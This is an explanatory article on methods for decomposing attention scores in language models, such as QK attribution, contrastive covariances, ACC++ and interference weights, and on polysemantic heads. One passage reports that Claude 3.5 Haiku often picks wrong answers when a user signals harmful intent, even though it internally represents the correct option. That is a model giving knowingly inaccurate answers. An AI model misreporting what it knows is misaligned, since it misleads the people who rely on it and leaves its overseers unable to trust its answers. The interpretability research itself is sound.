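An attention score is a single number computed from residual vectors that hold many properties of the text. A head that attends from the end of a quiz question to the right answer might be responding to the answer's correctness, its place in the list, or the fact that it is a number, and the attention pattern would look the same in each case. Several methods now split scores into contributions from particular properties of the query and key tokens. Rewriting a head in other coordinates leaves its scores unchanged, so splitting the score avoids some of the arbitrariness that affects lengths and angles among keys.

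### A score as a sum of feature pairs

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe QK attribution, a method they developed to fill a gap in attribution graphs. These graphs are diagrams of how a model reached a particular answer. Each node is a feature, and each edge gives one feature's contribution to another in a later layer. To keep these contributions linear, Anthropic's researchers had treated attention patterns as fixed. A graph could therefore show that heads had carried information from one token to another, but not why they had attended to the token it came from.

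QK attribution needs a way to write residual vectors as sums of features. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each vector from the few that apply to it. Researchers can then label a direction by reading the texts on which it is most active. For a query token and a key token, this gives

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q
x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_k

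The f's are the feature directions, a_i and c_j are their strengths at the two tokens, b is a constant bias, and e_q and e_k are whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Substituting both sums into x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, and leaving out the division by √d, gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms containing b + terms containing e_q or e_k

Each term in the double sum pairs one query feature with one key feature. If 100 features are active on each side, there are 10,000 such terms, and including the bias and error on each side brings the total to 102 × 102 = 10,404. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest.

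The terms sum exactly to the attention score because the error terms include everything the SAE misses. This would be true even of a useless dictionary, but the error terms would then make up nearly the whole score. The breakdown is informative only when a few feature pairs with sensible labels account for most of the score. A different SAE would also divide the same score differently.

Even so, the terms can reveal things that the score hides. Suppose the query has one active feature, with strength 2, and the key has two, with strengths 1 and 3. If f_iᵀ W_QK f_j is 1.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second, the terms are

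2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3  and  2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3

and the score is 0. A token with no relevant features at all would get the same score.

If a model normalises the residual vector before the head reads it, we first apply a linear approximation of that step to each feature. If the model uses rotary position embeddings, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which is not among the features in the residual stream.

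Explaining a head's score is of little use unless the head matters to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute head loadings, which divide an edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature at position s and a target feature at position t one layer later, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) × A_ts

where W_O, W_V and the attention weight A_ts all belong to that head. The bracket measures how well the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. A head gets a high loading only if it both attends to the source and writes something relevant, so the loadings leave out attention sinks that write almost nothing.

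If an edge spanned several layers, information could travel along it through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer avoids this, because each edge then crosses only one layer. However, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt under study.

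### Aunt Sally

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph had a strong edge from the token "Sally" to the answer "Sally". This edge means that the model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

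The head loadings picked out a small set of heads. QK attribution showed that these heads favoured name tokens of any kind, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. The textbook induction head instead matches exact tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the feature pair expected for such a head as "current token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key. Both accounts predict that the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". But if the heads favour names of aunts and uncles, the second "Aunt" should also attend somewhat to an "Uncle Bob" placed earlier in the story.

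Kamath and colleagues tested their account by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features of the token "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their keys, so the heads' values still contained everything about "Sally". With the features removed, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", having lost only the link to this particular aunt. Ablating the heads could not have shown this, because it would also have removed their output.

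To get this effect, the researchers had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. QK attribution on the original run could not have identified such backup heads, because those heads were not yet attending to "Sally".

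The account also has to explain how the token "Sally" came to carry the information that it names an aunt. Another set of heads attends from "Sally" back to "Aunt". A catalogue of attention patterns would probably list them as previous-token heads, but the largest terms in their scores paired "first name" features in the query with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key. This analysis ignores position, which presumably matters too, since a name in a text with several titles should attend to the one directly before it.

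One attention score can have several independent causes. In an example with a longer name, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The table shows how strongly two query features and two key features interacted.

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

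If the head compared the tokens along a single direction, each entry would be one number for the query feature times one number for the key feature, and the product of the two weak entries would equal the product of the two strong ones. These products clearly differ, so the table has a rank of at least 2, and the head carries out two separate matches and adds the results. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. In one of the other terms, the query's bias interacted with general name features in the key, so these heads lean towards names whatever the query token is.

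### Finding the correct answer

Another prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and the earlier graph showed only that information about "B" had come from the token "B". In the heads that carried this edge, the attention score depended on a "correct answer" feature on the key side. On the query side, the bias and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question both raised the score. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing one.

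Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, either alone or while raising it on the tokens of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. They could not explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appeared to combine with features from the question, but error terms, which represent what the SAEs failed to reconstruct, obscured the inputs from other tokens.

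The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Two groups of heads respond directly to the pairing of colour and object. Yellow in the query and banana in the key raise the scores of "concordance heads" and lower those of "discordance heads", and red in the query does the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of both groups, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer became "No". The same heads seem to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, they respond to a feature for numbers five apart together with the token "5".

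The eigenvalues of W_QK, which do not depend on the SAE, also support this account. They tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, as they would if concordance heads scored matching content highly and discordance heads scored it low.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study that applies QK attribution to a larger set of prompts, 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which option was correct, but the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong one.

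The attention scores showed why accuracy had fallen. A query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacted negatively with key features for harmful content, which reduced attention to the right answer. It hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature, although such an interaction had been the natural guess. Steering against "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

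Steering on the key side gave less clear results. Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but making the right option seem less harmful did not work consistently. Harm detection may be spread over several features or layers, and the error terms interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers had not worked out. The evidence for the query feature is therefore considerably better than the evidence for what it interacts with.

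### Competition between tokens

QK attribution explains a single score, but the attention weights depend only on the differences between the scores in a row. The largest term in a score may therefore have no effect on where the head attends, for example if it comes from a feature that every token in the text shares. The "correct answer" feature avoids this problem because it is more active on one option than on the others.

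Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every key, including negative ones, but they still have to look for the important cases of suppression by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" simply by giving A's keys higher scores. Anyone who examined only the pairs with high attention would see two unrelated behaviours.

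*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) simulates how key features compete for attention by treating every feature as if it were a token. It computes the score of each query feature with each key feature and applies softmax across all the key features. This shows which key features would receive the most attention if all of them were present at once. But a real text has only a few tokens, each with a mixture of features, so the top feature in the simulation may have no competitors in the text or may be absent from it.

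### Comparing keys that match with keys that do not

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use no SAE and no other trained dictionary. The researcher chooses a property and collects queries together with two kinds of keys, those that match the query in that property and those that do not. For each pair, the matrix qkᵀ lists the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, and its diagonal adds up to the score. The method takes the average of this matrix in each condition and subtracts:

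ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

A head whose queries and keys each have two coordinates shows why this isolates the property. The first coordinate holds the property of interest, z = ±1, and the second holds something unrelated, w = ±1. The query is (z, w) and the key is (z′, w′), where w′ is random. The top-left entry of qkᵀ is zz′, which is 1 when the property matches and −1 when it does not. The other three entries average to zero in both conditions, so ΔC has a 2 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. If w and w′ were related, the bottom-right entry would not average to zero, but it would still cancel in ΔC as long as the relation was the same in both conditions.

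A singular value decomposition (SVD) then extracts the directions. It expresses a matrix as a sum of parts, each of which pairs a direction among the queries with a direction among the keys and has a strength called its singular value. In the example, the only part pairs the query's first coordinate with the key's first coordinate. The number of parts needed to account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values is an estimate of the property's rank, the number of dimensions it takes up. The change of coordinates discussed earlier preserves the exact rank of ΔC but can alter its singular values, and therefore can alter this estimate.

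Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew the answer. A single head receives 16 items, each with two hidden codes and one of ten labels. In one version, the codes z₁ and z₂ are strings of r₁ and r₂ values of +1 or −1. The query contains both codes of one item, and the head has to find that item and output its label. Fixed random matrices turn the codes into vectors, with different matrices for the query (B₁, B₂) and the items (A₁, A₂), so the head cannot succeed by comparing the vectors directly. If we ignore noise and assume that the keys do not contain the label,

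q = W_Q(B₁z₁ + B₂z₂)  and  k = W_K(A₁z₁′ + A₂z₂′)

Multiplying out qkᵀ gives four parts. The two that mix one code with the other average to zero, because the codes are independent and have mean zero. The part with z₂ and z₂′ is the same in both conditions, since the matching and non-matching keys share the same second code. Only the first code is left:

ΔC = W_Q B₁ (E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

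where z₁′ is now the code of a key that does not match.

The researchers trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions on codes of various lengths, and most of the heads reached 99% accuracy. The method recovered both ranks correctly as long as the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In a 16-dimensional head with r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 5, the queries and keys projected onto the directions for the first code formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three ±1 values. Queries and keys with the same code fell into the same cluster.

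They then swapped the property between two keys. With V holding the key directions found by the SVD, the projection P = VVᵀ picks out the part of a key that lies in their subspace, and

k_new = k + P(k_target − k)

gives the correct item's key the code of another item while leaving the rest of the key alone. The other item gets the first one's code in return. Over 51,200 test samples, swapping both codes moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions moved much less. This control gets weaker as the codes fill up the head, because swapping a random subspace then replaces nearly the whole key.

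When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones. The head had stored the codes in superposition, and parts of the first code in the query interacted with parts of the second code in the key. Heads with enough dimensions tended to give each value of a code its own direction, although the researchers had defined the code as one property. The method thus finds the subspace for whatever property the researcher chooses, which may not be a unit that the model uses.

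### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

For Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then ask for the items in one category, such as fruits. They chose the three heads that put the largest share of attention on the requested items. They took the query from the last token, matching keys from items in the requested category, and non-matching keys from all other items.

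Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1, so together they span five dimensions. Within this subspace, the queries for a category line up with the keys of its members. In 1,000 new prompts, swapping the parts of two keys that lie in this subspace shifted attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, and worked far better than swapping five random dimensions. But some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also respond to something outside the subspace.

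The comparison is less clean here than in the artificial task, where the researchers could hold the second code fixed. Fruit and vehicle words differ in more than category, perhaps in typical length or frequency, and ΔC includes any such difference that the head's queries and keys reflect. The swap shows that the subspace affects attention, but not that it encodes only category.

The second set of prompts places nine objects in nine boxes, as in "the jam is in box Z", then asks which box holds one of them. Earlier research had found that models can solve this by order (the jam came second, so find the second box) or by the object's identity, which Lee and colleagues call the lexical mechanism. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object while shuffling its place in the list. To isolate identity, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in the object in question, such as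 jam or pen.

In the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace rank 9 or 10. These ranks levelled off once there were enough objects, so they do not simply reflect the number of objects in the prompts. Swapping either subspace moved part of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The order swaps used objects that were not used to find the subspace, which makes it less likely that the subspace held information about one particular object. The researchers ran the same swaps for categories and boxes in Qwen 3-4B Instruct and present it as a second language model in which the method finds such subspaces.

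Because the score is linear in the query, the subspaces also divide up each score. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the identity subspace, and a remainder:

q = q_order + q_identity + q_rest

The dot product of each part of the query with a key gives that part's share of the score. In one example, identity contributed more than order, though this may be because its subspace has more dimensions. The order part also favoured one wrong box and the identity part another, and these errors are easy to miss after softmax. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property the researcher removes first, so the shares depend partly on that order of removal. The remainder, like the error terms in QK attribution, shows how much of the score the two properties don't explain.

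### Judging causes by the attention weight

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which takes its candidate directions from the weights. A researcher therefore doesn't need to guess the relevant property in advance, as with contrastive covariance, or have a dictionary, as with QK attribution. ACC++ applies an SVD to W_QK to get pairs of directions through which the head can compare tokens. It then splits the residual vector into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, and treats each output along each direction as a possible cause of the attention. The method removes the most influential candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. A candidate that raises every key's score equally does not count, because removing it leaves the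 softmax unchanged.

Repeating this for each earlier head traces a circuit for a single prompt. For prompts like the one about Mary and John, the circuits in GPT-2 small had 154 connections on average. An earlier version of the method, which used a linear stand-in for softmax and selected components and directions separately, found 639. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 with the earlier version to 215 with the newer one.

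The circuits also showed that one head can attend in the same way for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a name-mover head in GPT-2 attends to "Kelly". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". In prompts where the correct name comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, and the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An attention map would show the head attending to the correct name in both kinds of prompt.

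A language model writes these labels from texts on which a signal is strong. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if a second language model judged that its label fits those texts more often than random ones, which is an easy test to pass. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and its threshold is based on a rule of thumb.

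It further assumes that the directions from the SVD correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proves that they do in a simplified setting, where a head should attend only when one particular feature is in the query and another is in the key, and all features are spread evenly in every direction. When features are correlated, the SVD directions tilt away from them. The directions within each side of an SVD are always at right angles to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. In the paper's small trained models, the features that mattered to the head did move nearly to right angles. Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the evidence there is indirect.

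### Interference weights

The quantity f_iᵀ W_QK f_j depends only on the model's weights and the two feature directions, so it can be computed for every pair without running the model on any text. The largest values are not a reliable guide to a head's general rule, because training can't set each pair's value separately. A head with 64-dimensional queries that reads a 512-dimensional residual stream has only 65,536 query and key weights, while 10,000 features form 100 million pairs. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) expected that most pairs would not matter to a given head and would only add noise to its scores, with practically no effect after softmax.

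Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied where such values come from. In one example, three features have to share a plane, with directions 120° apart, and a circuit is meant only to copy each feature. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and, since cos 120° = −0.5, a weight of −0.5 to each of the other two. These −0.5 interference weights serve no purpose and exist only because the plane has too few dimensions. Olah and colleagues trained two small networks that differed only in their random seed. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them.

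Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with four heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They rewrote it as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured a connection's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness by how much removing it raises the loss. They define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful.

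Their clearest example is the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output, which raises the probability of "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. It does little damage because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", which lead to plausible capital letters such as "T" and "E". An explanation of the model that began with its largest weights would therefore begin with a connection that slightly worsens its predictions. But large weights are not always misleading. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would hope.

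About 105 million of the connections belong to the QK circuits, one for each pair of tokens or positions in each head. To measure their effect, Turner and colleagues had to take softmax into account. Removing an amount w from the score of a token with attention weight A changes the weight to

A′ = A e^(−w) / (1 − A(1 − e^(−w)))

In the earlier worked example, where the head's scores are 2 and 0, subtracting 2 from the first score lowers its attention weight from 0.88 to 0.5. With scores of 10 and 0, the same change lowers it only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. The effect also depends on what the OV circuit writes, since moving attention between two tokens that contribute the same thing does not change the output. A QK weight can therefore be large and regularly in use without affecting any prediction. On average, the QK weights were less effective than direct connections to the output, but here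 too the most effective ones were helpful.

A QK attribution for one prompt includes only features that are active in it, so it leaves out the many pairs that never occur together. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying single prompts. A general claim about a head doesn't have this protection. In the study of harmful questions, the interaction between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. If the values followed a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be at least as negative, and a dictionary with millions of features would contain a vast number of such pairs. The comparison shows that the interaction is unusually strong, but only the steering experiments show that the model's answers depend on the query feature.

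Removing the interference does not make even a tiny model readable. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised perplexity by about 1%, and deleting 85% raised it by about 7%. That still leaves tens of millions of connections, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all connections were helpful on average, if only slightly, so a better measure of importance would not shrink the list by much. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units for this model, and that better ones would require far fewer connections.

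## Four attention heads examined in one language model

Kamath and colleagues explained why certain heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the right answer of a multiple-choice question. These heads run on all the text the model processes, and very little of it is multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, therefore examined one of these heads again, along with three others in the same model, on a broad sample of text.

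The researchers used HeadVis, a tool they built for the purpose. It ranks heads by measures such as the induction score, shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly, and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs. It also runs QK attribution and OV attribution, a matching method for what the head writes. Anthropic's internal version lets a researcher type in a sentence and see where the head attends.

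### A head that matches rhymes

HeadVis measures the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, which the score does not detect.

In one poem, an induction head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred earlier, so the head can't be matching a repeated token, as a textbook induction head does. The attention pattern doesn't show what the head matches instead. In the QK attribution, the largest term paired a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, which suggests that the head matches sounds here.

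The OV circuit works as it does in any induction head. It reads a feature for "current token is a line break" and writes one for "say a line break", which is a good prediction after a word that completes a rhyme. Luger and colleagues conclude that only the QK circuit is fuzzy. They found other induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

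The labels refer to sounds, but "gleam" and "dream" also share their last three letters. Testing the head on "gleam" and "theme", which rhyme but end in different letters, would help show whether it responds to sound or spelling.

Even heads that match exact tokens can differ in how many tokens need to match. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. They took real text where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before and replaced the first of the two with a random token, so that only one still matched. One head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

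### A head with three behaviours

Researchers knew the second head from work on how the model keeps lines of text to a fixed width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and uses character counts from other heads to help compute the line's length. On ordinary text, it also attends from later pieces of a split year or long word to earlier ones. The tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit. In 1776, for example, the head attends from "776" to "1", and in "interpretability" it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

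Tokens that look different to us can have similar vectors, so the three behaviours might be a single behaviour in the head's computation. To check this, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head produced the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the head's vectors. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The outputs are the best evidence because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates for queries and keys.

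Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Vectors can vary widely along a direction that does not affect the attention score, and behaviours that overlap in the plot may separate along directions the plot leaves out. However, the clusters and token patterns together made them fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

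Luger and colleagues then tried every year in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns had suggested a limit. QK attribution on individual years had paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, a pairing that would fit every year from 1000 to 1999. A description such as "joins the two parts of a year" would therefore be wrong for the 13 years from 1987 to 1999. A purely behavioural test revealed this exception after the mechanistic analysis had not, and they do not explain it.

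### A head without a settled description

The third head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but no such question appeared in the texts on which it attends most strongly. Its patterns on those texts gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. PCA showed one continuous cloud in the queries, keys and outputs.

Attributions were more informative, showing that the OV circuit always copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit responded to key-side features for content that the model had marked as relevant and to query-side features for being about to produce such content. The examples included a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. But each involved a different set of features, so the head could have one general behaviour or many that share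 a template.

A head's weights can help decide between these, because they can map different features to the same key. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the rows of W_K are (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). The features (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are at right angles, but both become the key (1,0), while (0,0,1) becomes (0,1). The head therefore cannot attend to the first feature without attending equally to the second.

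Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that the features closest to it afterward were other marks of relevant content, although these had been nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. They found a similar result on the query side. When they did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

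This suggests that the answer-selection head treats many kinds of relevance alike. However, closeness was measured by cosine similarity, which depends on the coordinates of the keys, and some of the features listed as nearby may never affect the head in practice.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, identifying the thing the model is about to mention again, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest. "Relevant content" is too loose, since almost any token that a head attends to could be called relevant.

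### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head mostly attends between places, people and sports teams. In one text it attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head does not link teams to their own players. Luger and colleagues typed in sentences to test whether it links mismatched pairs instead. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

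A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each stating that five named cities are all in a certain country when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that favoured one of the five cities at random would have favoured the foreign one in 20% of sentences.

They then looked for this rule, which they call same-set suppression, in the queries and keys. They computed a query for each country from the phrase "The country X" and a key for each city from "The city X is well known", and subtracted the average query and the average key. To see what this isolates, let q̄ and k̄ be the averages, and write a country's query as q̄ + a and a city's key as k̄ + b. The score, before the division by √d, is

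(q̄ + a) · (k̄ + b) = q̄ · k̄ + a · k̄ + q̄ · b + a · b

For a given country, the first two terms are the same for every city, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term measures how much a city attracts attention from countries in general. Only a · b depends on both the country and the city.

The mean cosine between a and b was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities and has little effect on the scores of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign. The "discordance heads" of Kamath and colleagues similarly give low scores to matching colours and objects.

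How much attention moves also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which the cosines leave out. If the product of the two lengths, divided by √d, were 5, then a · b would contribute 5 × (−0.47) = −2.35 to the score of each of the country's own cities and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to that of the foreign one. If the third term were the same for all five cities, this gap of 2.4 would give the foreign city e^2.4 ≈ 11 times the weight of each of the others, or about 73% of the attention to the five. The sign of a · b, unlike the size of the cosines, does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

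On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one of the strangest, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country mentioned. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

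They also tried the other 51 African countries, for which the median attention was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia, as same-set suppression predicts, but half of these countries still lowered the attention by at least two-thirds. Being a country other than Zambia therefore explains only part of the original 0.87.

Luger and colleagues still had to explain why the word "a" carried a Zambian feature. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for heads that attend from "a" to this name and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to. This is an instance of what Elhage and colleagues had called K-composition, in which one head's output shapes another head's keys. Ablating the earlier head would test the link directly. Someone with only the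 text and the later head's attention pattern would see a country's name attending to "a" with no apparent reason.

Luger and colleagues think they have identified some, but not all, of what this head does with places. They could not cleanly separate this mechanism from whatever else the head does.

### Narrow prompts and ordinary text

Two of these heads were each found in a study of a single task, but both do more on ordinary text. The line-width head's extra behaviours are unrelated to its original task, while the answer-selection head's original task looks like a special case of a broader behaviour. Older research on smaller models contains examples of both.

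*Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To see what else one of these heads does, the researchers ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages and removed the head's direct contribution to the output. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. Some of the rest came from completing acronyms, copying earlier words, and predicting items further along in a sequence. Another 28.7% fitted none of these categories.

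Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found "negative heads" in GPT-2 small that lowered the logit of the right answer and seemed to serve no purpose. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) looked beyond those tasks and showed that one of these heads, 10.7, makes the model less likely to repeat words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the prompt about Mary and John, the right answer also repeats an earlier word, so the head lowers its logit too.

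To measure how much of the head this rule covers, McDougall and colleagues kept only its suppression of words that the model was already predicting and replaced everything else with averages. They compared the model's predictions with the originals using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

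The result was 76.9% over a large sample of web text. The test requires a rule that clearly defines what it covers, and nobody has such a rule for the answer-selection head. The rule for head 10.7 is also incomplete, because it does not predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will act.

Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that makes ablations hard to interpret. If researchers remove the name-mover heads, the model no longer strongly predicts the right name, so the negative heads stop pushing it down. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later parts of the model.

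### One head with several behaviours

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common polysemantic heads are by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer, then measured each head's share of each feature's direction. For every head, they read the ten features in which its share was largest. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that the other 90% or so have at least two different tasks.

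They confirmed one case by ablation. Head 10.2 seemed to both repeat digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete web addresses. On test prompts for each task, removing this head affected the model's loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure depends on human judgement about which features are related. This method might well count the answer-selection head as polysemantic, because its features for quiz answers, sentiment and dialogue look unrelated until one examines what the head's weights do to them. On the other hand, the method covers only ten features, so a head that passes could have other behaviours further down the list.

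Luger and colleagues point out that an attention head can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a head writes (1,0) when it joins the parts of a year and (0,1) when it links two line breaks. A later layer can pick out the line breaks by reading only the second coordinate. A single MLP neuron cannot separate two meanings this way, because everything it writes lies along one direction. Later layers would need other neurons to distinguish its meanings, which is superposition by definition.

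A layer would show attention superposition if it had more behaviours than heads, with each behaviour spread over several heads and each head involved in several behaviours. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head's polysemanticity involves superposition. They would like someone to split such a head into three, each with one behaviour, and check that the three together reproduce the original output. Kadem and Zheng note that ablating the whole head can't separate its behaviours.

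### One behaviour across several heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" from experiments at Anthropic. They trained networks with 100,000 features to imitate single layers of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could move information between tokens using any mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features were also more likely to attend between tokens that seemed unrelated.

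A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM" of behaviours spread across heads. Three researchers, including Jermyn and Luger, worked on both reports. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is based on how well a whole set of features fits a layer, whereas a confirmed example would require identifying a specific behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues had called the comparison a "moderate update" towards superposition and presented their work as preliminary.

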